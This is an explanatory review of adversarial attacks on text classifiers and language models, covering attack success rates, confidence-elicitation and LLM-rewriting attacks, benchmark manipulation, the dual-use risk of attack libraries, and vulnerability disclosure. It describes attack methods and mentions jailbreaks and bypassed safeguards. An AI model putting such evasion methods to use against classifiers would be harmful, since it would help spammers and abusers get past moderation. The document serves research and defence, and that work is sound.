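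With 1,000 texts in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the three-point difference is about two points, so the attack probably has a small effect. With 200 texts, the margin is about 4.5 points, so the whole difference could be due to chance. These margins treat the two sets of answers as independent. A paired test, which compares the two answers for each text, may be more precise.

The comparison also assumes that the attack gets only one try per text. Most attacks keep querying until the label changes, which gives noise many more chances. If every query has an independent 4% chance of a random flip, an attack that makes 20 useless changes will still appear to succeed on

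1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

of the texts. A noise floor of 4% would then be far too low for comparison. The tester needs to take the text that the search found and send it again, as Hu and colleagues did.

Taking the majority of three new answers can remove most of the remaining noise. If each answer has an independent 4% chance of flipping, two or more of the three will flip only about 0.5% of the time. But the noise may come from a few borderline texts. If the model's answer is a coin toss on 8% of the texts and never varies on the rest, the average flip rate is still 4%, and a majority vote doesn't lower it. The tester should measure the noise floor with the same voting rule as the attack, instead of calculating it from single answers.

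Testers can also run the classifier on each original text several times and exclude texts that get varying answers. This makes the results cleaner, but it also removes texts that are probably easy to attack, so testers should report how many they excluded.

### Asking the model how sure it is

When a model returns only text, without a confidence score, an attacker can ask the model for one. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) tried this in *Confidence Elicitation* with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used one prompt to request up to 20 guesses at the label, and a second to ask how confident the model was in each, from "lowest" to "highest". They converted the replies to points and treated each label's share of the points as its probability.

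For example, suppose the model answers "positive" 15 times with high confidence, worth 4 points each, and "negative" five times with low confidence, worth 2 points each. Ignoring a small correction in the published formula, the score for "positive" is 60 / 70, or 86%. An attack can keep any synonym that lowers this score, much as TextFooler does with BERT's probabilities. Formento and colleagues used the same kind of synonym vectors as TextFooler, but changed at most five randomly chosen words.

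The table compares their attack with three others on Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Guided by | Film-review sentences | News topics | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Fool | Nothing; a language model picks synonyms | 2.2% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| TextHoaxer | Labels | 8.4% | 19.4% | 24.7% |
| SSPAttack | Labels | 9.7% | 26.7% | 29.7% |
| Formento and colleagues' attack | Stated confidence | 19.7% | 30.7% | 45.7% |
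| *Accuracy before the attack* | | *90.6%* | *61.6%* | *60.2%* |

Using the model's stated confidence to guide the search roughly doubled the best earlier result on film reviews. The high rates in the last two columns are partly due to a weak classifier. Llama-3-8B got only 60% of the yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would get about half, so many of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses that were easy to change.

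Some successes in the film-review result may not be valid, because Formento and colleagues checked meaning with an automatic similarity score. One success changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", which some readers might no longer take as praise. The rate of valid successes for this attack is therefore probably below 19.7%, though a search that could change more words might find more valid ones.

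Successful attacks on film reviews averaged 26 queries, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. But each confidence check takes two prompts, so the saving is smaller if the paper counts them as one query. As a defence, Formento and colleagues suggest looking for users who repeatedly submit the same text with slight changes.

### Texts rewritten by another language model

A language model can also write the attack. *From Insight to Exploit* describes a simple version in which one model rewrites a text and, after each attempt, gets feedback on whether the target's label changed and whether the meaning seemed close enough to the original. It gets up to eight more rounds of feedback. A more elaborate version uses separate models to explain the target's answer and plan the next rewrite.

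The researchers attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which they had prompted to detect spam, abuse and fake news. They compared their attacks with PromptAttack, an earlier method that uses a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, but doesn't adapt to the target's answers. The results for GPT-4o were as follows.

| Task | PromptAttack | Simple rewriting | Elaborate rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
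| Spam text messages | 1.0% | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| Other spam | 0.0% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Fake news | 1.2% | 63.1% | 65.5% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Hate speech | 0.0% | 92.0% | 96.8% |

PromptAttack did no better against Llama-3-70B. Its highest success rate was 1.1%, even though the researchers had switched off its limits on how much a text could change. These results support JevAdvBench's finding that small, familiar edits are a weak test of large language models.

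The success rates for rewriting are harder to trust. A language model scored how similar each rewrite was to the original, and the attack accepted scores of at least 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama-3-70B. When the researchers read some of the output, they found milder versions of abusive comments, spam without its links or phone numbers, and some fake news with invented scenarios. Llama-3-70B also gave high similarity scores to short fragments of the original messages. The 96.8% success rate for hate speech may therefore include many false successes.

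The same problem affects the transfer results. The researchers saved the elaborate attack's successful rewrites and gave them to other classifiers, which mislabelled 68% to 100% of them, depending on the task and the model that wrote the attack. This could mean that the classifiers share a weakness, or that the original labels are no longer correct for many of the rewrites. People would have to relabel the rewrites to find out.

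Testing with the elaborate attack on GPT-4o cost about 7 cents per text, or $70 for 1,000 texts. The simple version cost 1.5 cents per text, or $15 for 1,000. Except on text messages, spending the extra $55 improved results by less than five percentage points, so a tester with a fixed budget could reasonably use the simple version and spend the rest on human readers.

### Attacks without queries to the target

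An attacker may be unable to query the target at all. *Q-FAKER* handles this by training a substitute classifier on different data for the same task. The language model GPT-2 keeps the first half of a text and writes a new second half, while the substitute's gradients steer it towards wording the substitute would mislabel. The attacker gets one attempt at the real target.

The attack's success depended heavily on the task. It fooled BERT classifiers on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two tests for sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two tests for spam. Four people checked 50 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets. They gave the expected label to 82% of the altered sensitive-information texts and 84% of the originals, so the changes mostly preserved the labels. The average rating for preserved meaning was 3.8 out of 5, slightly below the 4 that Morris and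 colleagues required.

The paper also compares the attack with recipes from OpenAttack that were limited to ten queries per text. TextFooler failed almost completely, which was inevitable for most texts because ranking the words alone takes more than ten queries. Its failure shows that the recipe doesn't suit so few queries, but is little evidence of the newer attack's strength. All the targets were trained classifiers of BERT's generation, so the results may not carry over to prompted models.

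Testers can also avoid searching against the target by reusing texts altered for another model. Hu and colleagues sent the texts they had made for Jev to eight open models. Edits to characters, words and sentences together flipped between 6% and 12% of correct answers, while added background, opinions and arguments flipped between 54% and 91%. The eight models therefore share Jev's weakness to misleading content.

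Older word-level attacks can still make language models less accurate, at least older models. In the AdvGLUE++ tests by Asante and colleagues, texts altered by attacks such as TextFooler, TextBugger and PSO lowered the accuracy of the basic and chat versions of LLaMA-2 by between 0.1 and 41.6 percentage points, depending on the task and the version. This is reason enough to include these attacks when testing a newer model.

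### How an attack can change a ranking

Altered texts can also distort comparisons between models. Dubrovsky and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to see whether an attack on one model would lower the scores of others. They took 285 questions and ran three open models on their own computers so that they could read the probabilities of the four answer letters. They then used BAE from TextAttack to alter the questions or instructions, but not the answer options.

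| Model under attack | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 69% | 53% |

Each attack did the most harm to the model it was made for. Qwen2-7B led on the original questions, but Llama-3.1-8B scored eight points higher on the questions altered to attack Qwen2-7B. If someone published those altered questions as a neutral robustness test, the test would be biased against Qwen2-7B, as AdvGLUE was against BERT.

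The new order is less certain than it looks in the table. With 285 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is seven or eight points if the scores are independent, so even Qwen2-7B's original five-point lead could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the paper also gives Qwen2-7B a score of 69%, instead of 52%, for what appears to be the same attack. One of the figures may be a mistake.

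Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a constraint that accepted an altered question only if the target model got it wrong and the other models got it right. With this constraint, an attack on Qwen2-7B lowered its score from 74% to 58%, while the score of the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%. Some of the paper's other results with this constraint come only from chemistry questions, so they can't be compared with scores on the full set.

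In another experiment, a language model learned to paraphrase questions in ways that favoured or harmed Qwen2.5-7B. The paraphrases lowered Qwen's score from 81% to 71% with little effect on the other two models. Raising the score was harder. The best version raised it to 86%, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 points on the same questions. A benchmark's owner could therefore reword questions to help a favoured model or hurt a rival.

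Attacking each model separately, under the same constraints and query budget, would give a fairer ranking. In the table, this means comparing Mistral-7B's 47% with Qwen2-7B's 52% and Llama-3.1-8B's 53%. The spread is then six points, compared with 15 on the original questions, and the top two models are practically tied.

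## What publishing attack tools could make worse

An attack library runs the same search for a developer testing a spam filter and for a spammer trying to get past it. Dual use means that a tool or finding can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and misuse is the harmful use.

Misuse usually means using a tool for a purpose its makers did not intend. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of remote desktop software, which support staff use to repair computers and intruders use to keep control of them. This definition fits attack libraries poorly, because their makers intend them to be used to attack classifiers. A legitimate tester attacks their own copy of a model or has the owner's permission, but the software cannot check either.

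Lent and colleagues also discuss a checklist for language researchers in general, which includes the question of whether anyone could use their work to harm, oppress or manipulate people. They observe that for security research the answer will typically be yes. Researchers therefore can't use the checklist to tell a dangerous release from a harmless one. To do that, they need to estimate how much the release adds to what attackers can already do.

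### Routes from a tool to harm

A library lowers the skill an attacker needs. Someone who can install Python software and write a wrapper around the target can run TextFooler from a library without understanding word vectors or sentence encoders. The library also saves time, because rebuilding a published attack is as slow and error-prone for a spammer as it was for the researchers who built TextAttack. But the attacker still needs to be able to query the classifier.

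Automation also increases the volume of attacks. Asthana and colleagues produced the 1.5 million successful attacks in TCAB over twelve months, an average of about 4,100 a day, and list a single high-end desktop graphics card as their hardware. However, they attacked their own copies of the classifiers, so they did not face the account suspensions that someone attacking a live platform might.

Published success rates let an attacker compare methods without trying them all, but they are only a rough guide. On the film-review sentences in TCAB, TextFooler succeeded 94% of the time and VIPER 63%. On full-length film reviews, TextFooler succeeded 51% of the time and VIPER 88%. Since the ranking changed between two collections of film reviews, it may well change again on a live website.

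Asthana and colleagues acknowledge that attacked texts could also help someone make attacks that are harder to detect. An attacker can learn what to avoid from the same examples used to train a detector. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe a similar problem with Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news articles. After the detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless it could train on many of them.

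### The case for concern

The argument for worrying about attack libraries is that they work on almost any text classifier, and that an attack made for one classifier will often work on another because many share the same base models and therefore the same weaknesses. Another part of the argument is that when an attack works, the owner can't repair the model the way a programmer repairs a line of code.

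The tools are known to run on many classifiers. Asthana and colleagues ran twelve ready-made attacks against 18 classifiers, and most black-box attacks require only a classifier's scores. But an attack that runs on every classifier may still be weak against some. Synonym swaps flipped only 9% of correct answers from Jev, the commercial language model tested in 2026.

There is less evidence about shared base models. Asthana and colleagues write that the wide use of standard designs and pretrained models has made text classifiers less diverse and so increased the risk, but they don't measure the effect. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) similarly write that so many image systems start from networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of pictures, that an attacker can guess some of their details.

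Results are mixed on how often attacks made for one model also fool others. In a discussion mainly about image classifiers, Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. With text, 36% to 59% of the successful word-level attacks behind AdvGLUE fooled all three target models, though some did so by changing the text's meaning. Small edits made for Jev flipped only 6% to 12% of other models' correct answers. Such low rates would discourage someone who wants one particular comment published, but a spammer who sends 100,000 messages and gets 10% of them past a filter still delivers 10,000.

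The claim about repair has the best support. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send out the fix as an automatic update. Retraining a classifier seldom removes a weakness completely, as Yoo and Qi's experiments with adversarial training showed. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and such a model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

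They also calculate how much accuracy a company can afford to lose. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other inputs, and that all mistakes cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models then do equally well when

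*z* = *A* × *p*.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

With *k* = 10, the company could accept a loss of up to 8.7 points. A company may reasonably leave a known weakness unfixed if attacks are rare and do little harm, and a published attack would then keep working.

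Companies can still protect the system around the model. Raff and colleagues suggest restricting who can submit inputs, adding hand-written rules, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. These measures can make the weakness much harder to exploit, though they don't remove it.

Even if all of this is right, a library adds to the danger only if there are people who want to evade a classifier, can run a library but can't build an attack themselves, and have no easier way to get the same result. The claim that such people exist has the least evidence of any part of the argument.

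### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined data from a security company whose system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks known for decades.

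In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries doesn't measure the human effort an attack takes.

This evidence has gaps. The phishing samples were ones the detector was unsure about, so they would exclude any page that fooled it completely. The detailed check also covered few pages. If the team had examined 100 and found no sign of an attack library, the true share of pages made with one could still have been as high as 3%. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

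Their question is also narrower than the one about attack libraries, because most library recipes don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, which is closer to what TextFooler does. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, supports the sceptics. It considers the most practical attacks to be simple blind changes that need no queries or knowledge of the model. If such changes work, an attacker has little use for a library's search.

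Live systems also contain more than a classifier, though researchers often study models in isolation, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Facebook's spam defence, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries. The system also takes time to reach a verdict, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn which version of a message worked. If 85% of altered messages got past the text classifier, but other checks independently stopped 90% of those, only 8.5% of the altered messages would arrive.

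There appears to be no documented case of anyone using TextAttack, OpenAttack or TCAB to harm a live system. The closest recorded incidents did not involve these tools, and researchers carried out most of them. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight attacks that other publications had presented as "real-world", most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one, outsiders built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter, found attacks that fooled the copy, and used them against the real filter. They told Proofpoint, and Raff and colleagues rate the risk as low because other parts of the detection system still worked. In the clearest malicious case, which did not involve text, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million.

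Another of the eight involved Cylance, an antivirus product that a third party fooled by adding harmless-looking content to malicious files. Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, which Lowd and Meek published in 2005. The third party apparently found the attack without needing that paper, and Cylance hadn't prepared for it even though it had been published.

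The lack of documented abuse is only weak evidence that publishing attack tools is safe. A successful evasion looks like an ordinary comment, and a company that notices one has little reason to announce it. Methods for identifying which attack produced a text are also too unreliable to prove that it came from a particular library. Even Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against adopting robust models, consider evasion by attackers with limited knowledge realistic.

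### What defenders gain

Lent and colleagues argue that defenders need ready code more than attackers do. Alerts and incidents leave security staff little time to turn a paper into a test, while attackers have a strong incentive to do that work. Lent and colleagues also cite a report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. This finding supports giving defenders working code, but it also shows how closely attackers follow what researchers publish.

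A published attack library helps only the defenders who run it. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their machine-learning models. Anderson adds that most organisations that worry about the problem don't know how to begin. A library would give them a starting point, but only if they have someone to run the tests.

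Keeping attacks secret also has problems. Lent and colleagues note that most of the security field rejects secrecy as a defence because it is hard to maintain and makes people feel safer than they are. It is also too late to keep the existing libraries secret, since anyone could have copied TextAttack or OpenAttack years ago. Withdrawing them now would mainly inconvenience researchers and developers.

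### Weighing attack against defence

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare these effects. They wrote after a 2019 dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. Other teams defended publishing similar models with arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly disclose flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments apply to AI.

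Shevlane and Dafoe argue that how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Experts could have worked it out themselves, and people with no relevant skills can't apply it, so the people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends this zone to people with few skills, such as the "script kiddies" who break into computers with programs that others have written.

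Suppose 1,000 people want to get past a filter. Fifty could build an attack themselves, another 150 could run a published library, and 800 could do neither. Publishing a library would raise the number of capable attackers from 50 to 200. How many of the extra 150 would use it depends on whether they could already get past the filter by misspelling a few words.

The same two considerations apply to defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe add others. A publication does more good if it leads more people to work on a defence, if an effective defence is possible, and if that defence can spread easily. Software flaws usually meet the last two conditions, but master-key locks did not. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system in each building.

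Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are hard to change. That reason applies only partly to text classifiers, because a website can replace its filter for every user at once, though the new filter will have weaknesses too.

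They also reject the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

The next table applies their framework to three kinds of release.

| | Attack library | Dataset of attacked texts | New attack on a named product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Skilled ones could, from published papers | Yes, by running a library | Perhaps not for a long time |
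| Can they use it at once? | Yes, with some programming and a target that answers queries | Seldom, since the texts fooled particular older models | Yes, if the description is complete |
| What do defenders gain? | A way to test and retrain any classifier | Examples for training detectors | A warning about one weakness |
| How well can they fix the problem? | Partly | Partly | Sometimes fully, by changing the system around the model |
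| How easily does the fix spread? | Each operator must test and retrain separately | Each operator must train a detector | One company can update the product for all its customers |

Publishing a library of attack methods that are already public probably helps defenders more than attackers, provided enough defenders use it. Skilled attackers already have the papers, and less skilled ones may be satisfied with simpler tricks. Good evidence that attackers had used such a library against live systems would weaken this judgement considerably.

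A dataset makes less difference than a library to both attackers and defenders. Few attackers would want to repost TCAB's abusive comments, which other people wrote about topics that mattered to them. The main danger is that someone will study the comments to avoid detection, but anyone able to do that could probably generate similar data with a library.

A new attack on a named product is the most dangerous of the three on the day it appears, because it works against a real target and the company may not have had time to respond. It may also be the easiest to deal with, since one company controls the product. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the company learns of the attack before the public does.

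### When an agent can rebuild the code

Researchers who worry about misuse sometimes publish a method but withhold its code. This precaution relies on the difficulty of turning a paper into a working program, and AI coding agents are making that easier.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one chosen result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. They gave each agent the paper and whatever its authors had released. When code, data and a trained model were available, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. The best rate was 27% without the trained model and 15% without the code.

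Missing code is therefore still an obstacle, but the 15% success rate probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. The agents succeeded on five of 33 papers, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 32%. The test did not include the strongest public models, and each agent had only one attempt at each paper. Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of the computing time allowed. The agents' most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking parts of it against the paper's figures, which a person supervising the agent could correct. An attacker also needs only a method that works, even if its results don't match a published figure.

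Specialised systems can do better. In *CIPHER*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild eleven published attacks on image generators, four of them from the text of their papers alone. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

Agents also make released code usable by more people. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have nearly mastered CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning the code that accompanies a paper. In the example with 1,000 would-be attackers, suppose that agents could run any published library for all 950 people who can't build an attack themselves. If *r* is the chance that an agent can rebuild an unpublished program from the paper, releasing the code adds an average of

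950 × (1 − *r*)

capable attackers. At *r* = 15%, that is about 800, compared with 150 before agents existed. At *r* = 90%, it is 95. Withholding the code of a new attack could therefore matter more than it used to while agents are good at running code and poor at rebuilding it, then matter much less as they improve. The formula treats people as working alone. If one of them rebuilds the attack and shares it, the others no longer need the original code.

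Model providers can't fully control this kind of use, because three of the four agents in the test ran on models that anyone can download, including the one that did best when code was available. Defenders can use the same agents to rebuild an attack and test their own systems, which weakens the argument that they need researchers to release code. As agents improve, the description of a method will become the sensitive part of a publication, and a paper can't omit it without losing most of its value.

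### When evasion does good

Asthana and colleagues point out that altering a text to evade a classifier can protect someone's privacy or help them avoid political oppression, so better classifiers and defences could do harm. They give no actual cases. But the same software, trained on different labels, can block either threats or criticism of a government, and a method that makes one filter harder to evade will usually work for the other.

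In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the dissident would be the attacker and the censor the defender. A public library could help a dissident with few technical skills disguise a post, but the censor can also download the library and train a detector on its output. False alarms limit how a moderator can use such a detector, but a censor who doesn't mind blocking innocent posts or questioning the people who wrote them can tolerate far more false alarms. Attack labelling could help a website find a spam operation, but it could also help a government find a protest group whose members used a well-known recipe to protect themselves.

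The same uncertainty affects work on languages with few digital resources. Robustness tests for Tibetan, such as those built with HITL-GAT, could lead to classifiers that protect Tibetan speakers from fraud and abuse, or to ones that make those speakers easier to monitor. Lent and colleagues recommend working with representatives of the language community, but accept that waiting for the community's consent could leave its speakers exposed to attackers.

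## Deciding what to release and whom to tell first

A company can prepare for a new attack on its classifier only if the researchers who found the attack warn it in time. Papers on language-model security almost never mention such a warning. Lent and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, and examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024. The papers covered adversarial examples, backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model during training) and attacks that recover private data.

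Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned misuse, and those on adversarial examples were the least likely to. None reported coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling those responsible for a system about a flaw and giving them time to act before publishing it. 36% came without usable code because the link was missing or dead, or the repository was empty. Defenders therefore had no code from those papers for testing their own systems, and no reported warning.

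The lack of disclosure is less damning than it looks, because most of the papers attacked old open models such as BERT or classifiers the researchers trained themselves, so often no company's product had failed. Lent and colleagues also counted only what the papers reported, so a team that emailed a company without mentioning it would count as having told nobody. Their sample covers its own field well, since 70 of the 80 papers were among roughly 200 on the subject at the main computational linguistics conferences. It is weaker evidence about preprints, which Lent and colleagues deliberately left out and where they fear practice is worse.

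*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers in a neighbouring field, language-model agents built for hacking. Only one reported coordinated disclosure, but that figure is easy to misread, because the reviewers judged that disclosure did not apply to the other 53. A more telling result is that researchers bypassed a model's safeguards in 17% of the papers, and none of those papers mentioned reporting this to the model's provider.

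Disclosure is more established in computer security. Kohno and Acar (2026) reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that researchers used their ethics sections mainly to discuss disclosure, ethics-board approval and the protection of human subjects, and seldom to weigh the work's harms against its benefits. A researcher can therefore follow the disclosure routine without considering whether to publish the attack.

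### A checklist for misuse

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 language researchers in 2022. Of these, 77% considered misuse somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent it, 32% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer, and 23% said they tried to choose tasks that were hard to misuse.

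The survey was small, and nearly all the respondents worked in Europe or North America. People who volunteer for a survey about misuse probably care about it more than most, so prevention may be even rarer in the field as a whole. At least one volunteer was unsympathetic, however, and commented, "Please don't ruin science."

Kaffee and colleagues turned the answers into a checklist of eight questions. Five cover whether the researchers have stated the work's intended use and whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The other three cover whether the researchers sought help in limiting misuse, had relevant ethics training, and obtained an ethics board's approval.

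Lent and colleagues object that security researchers will typically have to answer yes. Their objection applies to the questions about possible harm but not to the last three, which are about what the researchers have done. Even so, a team could answer yes to all three without telling the company whose filter it had defeated. A checklist for attack research would also need to cover which systems fail today, who can repair them, and what each released file would let someone do that they can't already do.

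### How coordinated disclosure works

In its usual form, coordinated disclosure has four steps:

1. The researchers confirm the flaw and find out who is responsible for the system.
2. They send that organisation a private report that explains how to reproduce the flaw and when they intend to publish.
3. The organisation checks the report and works on a remedy, and the two sides agree on a date.
4. The researchers publish, with advice on how to reduce the risk.

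Lent and colleagues recommend making contact 60 to 90 days before publication and describing the disclosure in the paper. As a good example, they cite a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues, who reported a flaw to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

If nobody suitable answers, the researchers can contact a computer emergency response team (CERT), which passes on reports and coordinates the response. If the company has closed, publishing may be the only way to warn its customers.

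### Why text attacks fit the procedure badly

The third step assumes that a fix exists. Retraining a text classifier seldom removes a weakness completely. It might only lower an attack's success rate from 40% to 25%, and the two sides would have to decide whether that counts as fixed, so they should agree on a test and a target at the start. If the classifier is a hosted service, the company can change the model without showing customers a new version number, and the researchers may then be unable to reproduce their own result.

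Open models often have no active maintainer. Even if Google released a more robust BERT, the copies inside other companies' filters would stay as they are. Lent and colleagues still recommend making a best effort to report the weakness, such as by emailing the model's makers or opening an issue on the site that hosts it. Email is safer because the issue may be public.

An attack that works on one classifier may also work on hundreds. Reporting it to the owners of 200 models, at 45 minutes per report, would take a team 150 hours, or almost four working weeks. The recipients wouldn't save the team much of this work by telling one another. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose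 models might have the same weakness. The forms also differ widely, from seven fields at OpenAI's bug bounty programme to 53 at MITRE ATLAS.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to address this problem, with advice from 49 experts. It is an open-source form with six required fields that produces a standard report, which the researcher can download or send to many organisations at once. Several of the organisations have committed to receiving these reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

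Wide notification has a cost of its own. If each of 50 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%,

assuming that the leaks are independent. For a very general attack, telling everyone who could be affected comes close to publishing it. A team can limit the damage by sending the details only to organisations that can act on them, and a short warning to the rest.

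### Whether anyone will answer

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no disclosure channel, which leaves researchers with nowhere to send a report. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies.

They also report that adversarial examples were in scope 80% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaking. These percentages can't refer to all 264 companies, because most don't mention AI risks. Even if all 48 companies with AI-specific rules had taken a position on adversarial examples, 80% of them would be 38, or about one in seven of the 264. The largest group, 44%, accepts security reports but doesn't mention AI. A researcher has to ask these companies whether they consider a fooled classifier a security flaw.

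How a company handles a report may depend on how the researcher describes the problem. A misspelled insult that gets past a moderation filter is an adversarial example, but a company might treat a report of it as a complaint about content and send it to another department. Google, for instance, directs reports of content violations away from its main programme for AI vulnerabilities. A report that begins with the attack method and its success rate is less likely to be mistaken for a complaint about a single comment.

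Companies that do have a channel for reports may still not act on them. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues told several providers of commercial language systems that one invisible change to a text's encoding could make their models fail. Boucher's group received little response, and most providers made no repairs at the time. TextAttack now includes a recipe that uses invisible characters, so any provider that still hasn't acted is exposed to people who could not have developed the attack themselves.

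### What to release

Researchers can publish part of their work and withhold the rest, or share it only on request. *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack on language models that inspect suspicious software, but supplies no attack code, malware or ready-made text. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports successful jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It omits the exact prompts, which other researchers can request from the author.

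*ADVERSA* also explains that none of the three companies received a warning because the general strategies behind the prompts were already well known. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for withholding the prompts, which is that their exact wording could help attackers. If the wording would help an attacker, it would probably help the company too, and a private report would have taken little effort.

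| Release | What defenders get | What attackers get | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | A test they can run on any classifier | The same program | TextAttack |
| Code with a defence | The test and some initial protection | The program, and a defence to practise against | An attack published with a detector for it |
| Attacked texts only | Training data for detectors | Texts that fooled older models | TCAB |
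| Access on request | The full material, if they qualify | Little, unless someone leaks it | *ADVERSA* |
| Hidden test on a server | A score for their own model | Almost nothing | AdvGLUE's test set |
| Description without code | A warning, and a program to rebuild | The same, if they have the skill | *ALIBI* |

Publishing a defence with the attack helps only if the defence works, so the paper should report how well the defence performs when someone attacks it directly. Otherwise, operators may install a weak defence and stop looking for a better one.

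Access on request works only as long as someone answers the requests. Academic authors change jobs and email addresses, and the dead links that Lent and colleagues found show how quickly material can disappear. Authors also have to decide who qualifies. A researcher at a famous university is easy to verify, but the person who runs the spam filter at a small internet company may need the material more and have no publications to show. A CERT or a conference could handle requests for longer than an individual and apply the same rules to everyone.

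A hidden test helps attackers the least, but it can't replace the other options because an operator who learns only that a filter scored 55% doesn't know which texts it got wrong or how to improve it. Publishing a description without code offers less protection as AI agents get better at rebuilding programs from descriptions.

### What conferences require

The rules for publishing attacks changed several times in 2025 and 2026. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main computational linguistics conferences, has its own checklist, which includes a question about whether authors have discussed the risks of their work, such as adversarial attacks. Authors may answer no if they give a reason, and that answer alone can't lead to rejection. The guidance suggests restricting access to models and publishing defences alongside attacks.

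Since EMNLP 2025, completed checklists have appeared with accepted papers, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced. This should make authors more careful, since readers can now see their answers. But the checklist has no question about whether they told the owner of an affected system.

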